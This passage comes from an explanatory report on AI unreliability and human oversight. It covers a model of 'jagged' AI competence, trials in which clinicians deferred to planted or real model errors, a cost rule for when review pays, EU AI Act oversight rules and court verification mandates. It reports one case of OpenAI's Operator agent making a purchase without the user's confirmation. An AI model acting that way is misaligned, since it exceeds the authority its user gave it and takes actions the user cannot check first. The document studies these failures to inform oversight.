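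That is a reasonable rule for the examples he published, since companies could train on them, but it doesn't apply to tasks that nobody had seen when the model was trained. The common observation that every new test of easy tasks starts with low scores is weak evidence for his side, because test makers often discard tasks that models can already do.

The general explanation looks stronger for learning an unfamiliar game, because ARC's private games differ from its public ones and new models have also improved at an unrelated board game. Vision looks more like a set of separate skills. GPT-6 Astra has become good at tracing lines but still gets most of HumanSightBench's counting questions wrong.

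## Do people notice when the model is wrong?

People often don't notice. In an experiment published in August 2026, doctors who had the right answer switched to a model's wrong answer about a third of the time. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they kept their own answer about a third of the time. They missed more correct answers by keeping their own answer than by switching, because the model was right far more often than it was wrong.

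### Why an average score is a poor warning

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, treats the problem as one of missing information. The user in Gans (2026), *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, knows how good an AI model is on average but can't see how good it is at the task in hand. The set-up has four parts:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
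2. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ.
3. The AI model knows the correct answer at scattered points. Between two of these points, it fills in answers along a straight line from one to the other.
4. The user gains 1 from a perfect answer and less as the error grows. Doing without the model is worth 0.

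If a task lies at distance a from the known point on one side and distance b from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

error = ab / (a + b)

The model's error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It averages X/6 over a gap of length X. The user's payoff is 1 − error/q, where q is the largest error at which the model is still worth using. This limit is small when mistakes have serious consequences.

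Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone at a random point on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on a long span, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that the bridge is safe.

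A limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. Using the model for every task then has an average payoff of 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13, so the user would do better without it. Now suppose the user can see the pylons. The short spans and the 1.17 metres at each end of a long span are safe, and together they make up 43% of the bridge. Using the same model only on those parts raises the average payoff over all tasks to +0.24.

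If the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, using the AI system blindly is worthwhile only when q is at least 1/(3λ). Doubling λ halves the average error and shrinks the spans on the bridge to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones. In this model, a better AI system makes smaller errors, but the user still can't tell where the errors are.

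A benchmark would give 5 metres instead of 6.8 only if it counted each span once. If it sampled tasks as often as users encounter them, it would give 6.8, but users still couldn't tell from that average which span they are on.

### Learning where the model works

Users can learn which tasks a model does well by checking its answers. In Gans's model, each check helps them judge similar tasks but not distant ones, so they learn more slowly when tasks can differ in more ways. If it takes ten checks to cover tasks that vary in one respect, covering every combination of three such respects would take 1,000. Someone may soon learn when to trust a model they use for one kind of form, but may never learn this if they ask it about everything.

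One theorem's title, "A speed limit on mastery", is misleading. The theorem guarantees a minimum rate at which users become less uncertain if they deliberately test the least familiar tasks. It doesn't prove that learning has to be slow. A more convincing result is that people who avoid the tasks a model used to fail get no new evidence about those tasks, so they may keep avoiding them after a new version has fixed the problem.

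In Gans's theoretical model, users learn how reliable the AI is only by checking its answers or from a separate signal of its uncertainty. Real users may also recognize a wrong answer just by reading it. Experiments can measure how often they do.

### Consultants with a persuasive wrong answer

An influential early experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 gave the "jagged frontier" its name. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. Graders rated the quality of their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

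The researchers chose another task because it was beyond GPT-4's ability. The consultants had to recommend a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial clue in the notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview of prompting.

The published abstract says consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to be correct. That appears to mean 19 percentage points, since the two AI groups averaged about 65% correct. In relative terms, they were about 23% less likely.

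The wrong recommendations were also more persuasive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that using AI on this task made the work seem better but the answers less accurate. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have been more likely to approve a wrong one.

The experiment used a single task, chosen because the model would get it wrong, so it can't show how often consultants face such tasks. Current models might well find the clue in the notes. The result is still good evidence that skilled people can follow a model to a wrong answer on work most of them would get right alone.

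### Planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, both familiar from older automated systems in fields such as aviation. People overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Lahore tested the second form in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were correct for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other half. About 70% of the doctors consulted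 the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

After statistical adjustment, the doctors given flawed advice scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the errors misled many doctors, but the group's diagnoses in those cases were still right about 62% of the time.

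The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Doctors without a model scored 42.6% in an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, while the group with flawed advice in Qazi's trial averaged 73.3%. The comparison is loose because the doctors and perhaps the cases were different, but a tool can mislead people in some cases and still help them overall.

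Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of mammograms, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked. They also saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, which was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

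Each radiologist saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from differences in difficulty. The fall is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong.

People may defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate regardless of its label. A colleague's wrong suggestion might therefore do similar harm, though a model can give the same wrong suggestion to thousands of people.

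The International AI Safety Report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

### Real errors with convincing citations

Planted errors might be easier or harder to spot than the ones models actually make. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a tool that looks up medical texts and cites them, and judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer. They could then change their original answer.

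The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They were much more likely to take CORA's advice when they thought at least one citation supported it.

| | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor did not switch | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

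Trusting the citations was reasonable on average. On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not. But a cited passage can discuss the right disease without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. Lawyers have the same problem when a model cites a real case for something the case doesn't say.

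The table can't prove that the citations caused the doctors to switch. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. The 35% figure also comes from only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that separately vary the quality of the citations and the correctness of the answer.

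### Ignoring good advice

The same study shows why doctors with a model can do worse than the model alone. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%). The difference breaks down as follows:

- The doctors kept 31 right answers when CORA was wrong.
- They kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right.
- In six cases, they abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with.

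Overall, the doctors' judgement removed 36 more right answers than it added. If they had always known which answer to choose when they disagreed with CORA, they would have been right 94% of the time. Combining their answers with the model's could therefore have been more accurate than using either alone, but the doctors could not reliably tell which answer was right.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, all based on real patients and never publicly released. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

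The doctors may not have received the same advice that the model gave on its own, so this result doesn't prove that they ignored better advice, as people often claim, although some may have. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and gave the model the whole case. The doctors chose their own questions, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once before. The scoring also rewarded listing evidence for and against three diagnoses, which suits a model that writes thorough answers without getting tired. The model's score came from only three runs on the same six cases, and the confidence interval for its estimated lead over the doctors without AI ran from 2 to 30 points.

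Training may help. In the earlier Pakistani trial, where all the doctors had taken a course on AI, those with a model scored 71.4%, nearly 29 points more than those without one. Because the trial had no untrained group, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training. The doctors without a model also scored much lower than those in Goh and colleagues' trial, which left more room for improvement. The doctors using the model still scored 11.5 points less than the model alone.

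*AI Consilium* (2026) reports the same pattern in two later trials. In a 2025 trial, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the model gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better with both approaches than with their usual resources, but neither approach clearly beat the model alone.

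The people who could gain the most from a model may also be the least able to judge it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors diagnosed five cases each, before and after seeing a model's ten suggestions. Less experienced doctors improved significantly, while specialists did not. When the right diagnosis wasn't among the suggestions, doctors often failed to improve or did worse. Patients have even less medical knowledge, and those in the symptom study often dropped a chatbot's correct suggestions.

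### Accuracy cues and explanations

Better information about each answer can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors, as in the first trial, but this time both groups received them. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three models from different families.

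The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14 points doctors lost to planted errors in the first trial, though the trials used different models and the interval is wide. In Gans's terms, the traffic light shows the user roughly where the pylons are, while the benchmark score gives only the average span. The benchmark score therefore probably contributed less to the improvement, but the trial tested the two cues together and can't separate their effects.

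The ratings may work less well on mistakes that models make on their own. The researchers had inserted the errors in this test, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. If several models have the same weakness, as they do with some pictures, all three might approve a wrong answer.

Explanations have produced mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

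| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists had better advice to follow. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though there were fewer cases to compare.

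Doctors followed the model's wrong first choice more often when it gave a ranked list of diagnoses than with any other format. A list might be expected to make them more sceptical, because doctors routinely list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, so they could change a lot with different cases.

Other experiments suggest that explanations are a weak safeguard. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some explanations contained errors.

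### Where people clearly do better with AI

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from specialised systems that look for one kind of abnormality. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading work by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when a system pointed out possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without the system.

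Both combinations beat people working without AI, but the comparisons did not include AI working alone, so they don't show that either combination beat AI alone. They do suggest that a partnership is easier when the system points to a particular place that a trained doctor can look at straight away. A mistaken alert takes some time to check but need not lead to a mistaken diagnosis. With a written diagnosis, the doctor has to reconsider the whole case to know whether the model is right.

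People can miss what the system misses. Sánchez reports that readers became much less accurate when an AI system overlooked a cancer. In another study, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became part of their routine. That study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused the fall. If the loss of skill is real, people could become worse at catching a system's mistakes the longer they use it.

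### From experiments to everyday work

The planted errors appeared in half of the cases in Qazi's trials and 30% of the mammograms, far more often than most users would tolerate. Rarer errors would do less harm on average. If each flawed recommendation lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by 29 percentage points, as the first Qazi trial implies, a model that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points. But people who seldom see a mistake may stop looking for one, and each error would then do more harm than it did in the trial.

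Automation bias can also look rare or common depending on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. By the same count, Chanda and colleagues' doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. These figures show how often the problem arises. Measuring how well people resist it means counting only the decisions in which the mistake was possible. Chanda and colleagues' study had 48 of these, and the doctors switched to the wrong answer in 35% of them.

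Most of these experiments used written cases. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient again or wait for a test result, but may have less time. In the tissue study, time pressure did not change how often experts accepted wrong advice, but it seemed to make the errors that followed larger. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions during spoken consultations, a setting closer to practice, and also reported signs of overreliance.

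Evidence from working clinics is less alarming but also less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's report on the patient. A computer classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors were not just copying the chatbot. But the notes may also have been similar because doctors paid the report little attention, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong. In the Kenyan clinics, the clearer problem was that clinicians seldom fully followed the tool's advice, even when it was good.

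Many of the models are old, which matters more for some results than for others. A newer model might widen the gap Goh and colleagues found between doctors and the model alone, but it would change the planted-error results less, since the researchers chose the mistakes. A better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise, because it no longer makes the obvious ones.

Nearly all of these experiments come from medicine, so their rates may not hold for lawyers or programmers. A lawyer can look up a citation and a programmer can run a test, which should make some errors easier to catch, but the lawyers who filed invented cases show that people don't always check. To run comparable trials, researchers would plant realistic errors in legal briefs or code changes, vary how common the errors are, and measure how many the reviewers catch and how much correct work they reject.

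## When should a person check the work, and how?

Checking is worthwhile if the benefit of catching mistakes outweighs the reviewer's time and the harm from correct answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Court citations are usually worth checking because they are easy to look up and a false one has serious consequences. Checking may not be worthwhile when the model already does the work better than its reviewer. Few rules require a person to examine every output, and the EU's main rule on human oversight won't apply until December 2027.

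### The argument for review

Human review means a check by a person who can change or reject a model's output before it takes effect. The case for it in high-stakes work has four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably predict which outputs will be wrong.
2. Some errors do harm that nobody can undo.
3. A court or an employer can hold a person responsible, but not a model.
4. Reviewers catch enough errors to matter.

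Users mostly can't predict where a model will fail. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested often gave little warning of their failures, and the researchers would prefer a system that fails predictably to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Users do know some weak spots, such as legal citations and counts of crowded objects. Someone has to check more of a model's output when users know less about where it fails.

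Waiting for a reviewer can itself do permanent harm. If a clinic's chatbot can't send any advice until a doctor approves it, a patient having a stroke may wait while the doctor sees someone else. Review also raises the price of a service. Many people who ask a chatbot about the law can't afford a lawyer, so if a lawyer had to approve every answer, some of them would get no answer. The need for a check also depends on what the model recommends. A chatbot can send "Call an ambulance" at once, but a message telling someone with chest pain to stay at home should wait for a reviewer.

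### Blame without control

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, disputes the other two premises in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't. They are poor at judging when to override an algorithm, and training doesn't remove automation bias. Green argues that an oversight policy can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff.

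Some reviews are little more than a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months with help from an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. More ordinarily, overseers have tight schedules and "many cases to review", as Green says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

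An organisation can also be liable for output that nobody reviewed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The answer had come straight from the chatbot, but the airline had chosen the tool and could have paid someone to check it.

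The third premise is reasonable for a lawyer who signs a brief, because the lawyer can read the cited cases and refuse to file. It is much weaker for a clerk with hundreds of files, who may have neither the time to find an error nor the authority to stop it.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the evidence for public approval. Requiring evidence makes sense for private companies too. But many of the algorithms he discusses make predictions that an official can't check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. His findings are less discouraging for work that a reviewer can check by looking up a citation or running a program.

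### What a check is worth

Whether reviewers catch enough errors to matter depends on what the errors cost. Review pays when

e × c × L > R + H

Here, e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and L is the loss from an uncorrected error. R is the cost of reviewing one case. H is the average harm per case from right answers that the reviewer overturns.

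Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of cases, a reviewer catches half of them, and each missed error costs $10,000. Review then prevents an average loss of $100 per case (0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000). If the error rate is 0.2%, the average loss prevented falls to $10 per case.

Now suppose each review takes 20 minutes of a professional's time at $90 an hour, and the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 0.5% of the cases the model gets right. If those mistakes also cost $10,000 each, the totals are:

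| Per case | 2% errors | 0.2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $100 | $10 |
| Reviewer's time | $30 | $30 |
| Harm from right answers overturned | $49 | $50 |
| Net result | $21 gained | $70 lost |

As the model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to change by mistake. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, review at a 2% error rate improves the results only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about one right answer in 100. At a 0.2% error rate, the limit is about one in 1,000.

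The dermatology study shows how hard this can be. Its model, CORA, was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right, or about 10%. Their review would have reduced the total number of errors only if that figure had been below 5%. However, the study counted all errors equally, and a reviewer who catches a few deadly mistakes could still be useful even if they also overturn right answers in cases where doing so causes no harm.

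Very rare errors are worth checking for if each one could cause a large enough loss. If 0.2% of cases contain a mistake that costs $10 million, a check that catches half of those mistakes prevents an average loss of $10,000 per case. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of verifying answers, was the most common concern about AI. In the rule, c is usually the hardest number to find, because a reviewer's records leave out the errors the reviewer missed.

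### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will encounter about one error a day if the error rate is 2%, but only about one every two working weeks if it is 0.2%. Long runs of correct answers make it harder to stay alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

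The $10 figure in the example above assumes that the reviewer still catches half of the errors when they are rare. If the catch rate fell to 30%, review would prevent only $6 in losses per case.

One remedy is for an organisation to plant errors in AI output, which would give reviewers something to find and show how many errors they catch. Airport screening software already does this by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener that the images were false. The organisation would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors afterwards, since a false drug dose left in a patient's record could kill someone.

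### What different checks can catch

| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | Statements that clash with each other or with what the reader knows | Plausible errors and omissions |
| Checking sources | Invented cases and false quotations | Relevant sources that the model left out |
| Automated tests | Faults in behaviour that the tests cover | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
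| A second model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models make |
| Random sampling | Common errors and changes in the error rate | Rare errors, and any error outside the sample |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Mistaken deletions, payments and the like | Small mistakes that add up |
| Deciding before seeing the model's answer | Errors on questions the reviewer can answer | Errors that the reviewer makes too |

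Reading the entire output is a weak check on its own because the text gives no sign of what was left out. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of medical advice were omissions. A reviewer who lists what a good answer must contain before reading can check the output against that list.

Checking sources is more dependable because the reviewer has a definite task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* mentions a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Anyone who looked them up could have found both problems. Judging whether a real source supports the claim is harder, and the doctors who used CORA sometimes got this wrong.

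Automated tests are cheap to repeat and don't get tired. The Bun rewrite depended on them, though they still missed at least 19 faults.

A second model is most useful for choosing which cases a person should read. Suppose two models each get 2% of questions wrong, and half of each model's errors are the same wrong answer to the same question. Their answers will differ on 2% of questions. A person who reads only those cases will see half of the first model's errors, and at $30 a review the cost averages 60 cents per case. If that person always picks the right answer, the saving is $100 per case, the same as in the earlier example. With error rates of 0.2%, the cost is 6 cents and the saving is up to $10, so reviewing only the cases where the answers differ can still save money when reviewing every case would not. The share of errors that two models have in common varies by task, and comparing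 two long memos takes much more work than comparing two short answers.

The Swedish breast-screening trial also used software to score each mammogram for risk and decide which ones needed more human attention. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores and one read the rest, which reduced their reading work. A model can also pass a case to a person when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts this as reliable behaviour, but it works only if the model can distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones.

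Checking a random sample of outputs measures the error rate but doesn't protect people whose cases weren't checked. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 outputs without an error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting anything affected by a change to the model, prompt or tools, because the old evidence may no longer be valid.

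Agents take too many steps for a person to read them all, but a person can approve the irreversible ones. Software that the agent can't bypass has to enforce this approval. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends restricting an agent's authority as if the agent were "an untrusted service account", with independent controls that it can't waive. Each approval request should state the consequence of the action, because "Delete 1,200 live customer records?" is easier to judge than a line of code. People are also more likely to read these requests if they are rare.

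Deciding before seeing the model's answer protects the reviewer's judgement from its influence. The doctors in the dermatology study gave up 17 right answers after seeing CORA's wrong ones. If every disagreement with CORA had gone to a second doctor, that doctor might have recovered some of them. But the reviewer has to do the whole job without help, so the model saves no time. This check is best kept for decisions important enough to justify doing the work twice.

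### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can skip this step where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

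None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and health insurance pricing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary programming and a private lawyer's research are not on the list of sensitive uses.

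*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that regulators can't easily use traditional tests to judge compliance with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment, perhaps with planted errors, to find out whether staff would notice a wrong answer. The paper says Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

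EU data-protection law also restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Green's criticism applies here because an organisation may try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

### What courts and professional bodies require

American courts increasingly tell filers exactly what to check. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court has made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI. The court, based in Denver, published its proposal in September. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that cites Reuters, filers would have to certify that a person had checked four things:

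- Every case and other source exists.
- The quotations are accurate.
- The citations and legal analysis are sound.
- The filing meets procedural and ethical rules.

The proposal covered lawyers and people representing themselves. Under it, the court could fine a lawyer or dismiss an appeal over an unchecked filing. The rule could take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings, and another federal appeals court dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Denver court's clerk told Reuters that filings prepared with AI kept breaking the existing rules. A list of specific checks should help people who don't know what to look for, but it may do little for lawyers who know what to check and don't do it.

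Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges imposed a similar duty in June 2026. The duty also covers evidence produced by AI, and breaching it can end a case. Florida's Supreme Court has also issued a rule on the problem, according to Rabb's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

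In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association said that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all, if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. Under this opinion, lawyers can check a sample for some work, whereas the new court rules call for a check of every citation.

In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended that lawyers in England and Wales remain responsible for the documents they sign, generally without having to declare that they used AI. The recommendations, which are not yet rules, are stricter for evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses would have to disclose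 enough about their use of AI for opponents to test the evidence.

### Medical and insurance decisions

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

Under California rules in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to assess requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The cost rule supports treating approvals and refusals differently, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health. The law's protection still depends on how carefully the professional reviews each request, as the Cigna case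 suggests.

Regulators allow some medical systems to make decisions without a person checking each case. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient without a doctor interpreting the image. In a test of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. An eye specialist sees the patients it refers, so a person checks its false alarms but not the cases it misses, although patients it clears are supposed to return for another test in 12 months.

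IDx-DR does only one task. In January 2026, Utah announced a broader experiment in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for many common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. If the doctors found no errors in the 250, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. That still allows up to 12 bad renewals in every 1,000, which may be acceptable for a skin cream but too many for a blood thinner.
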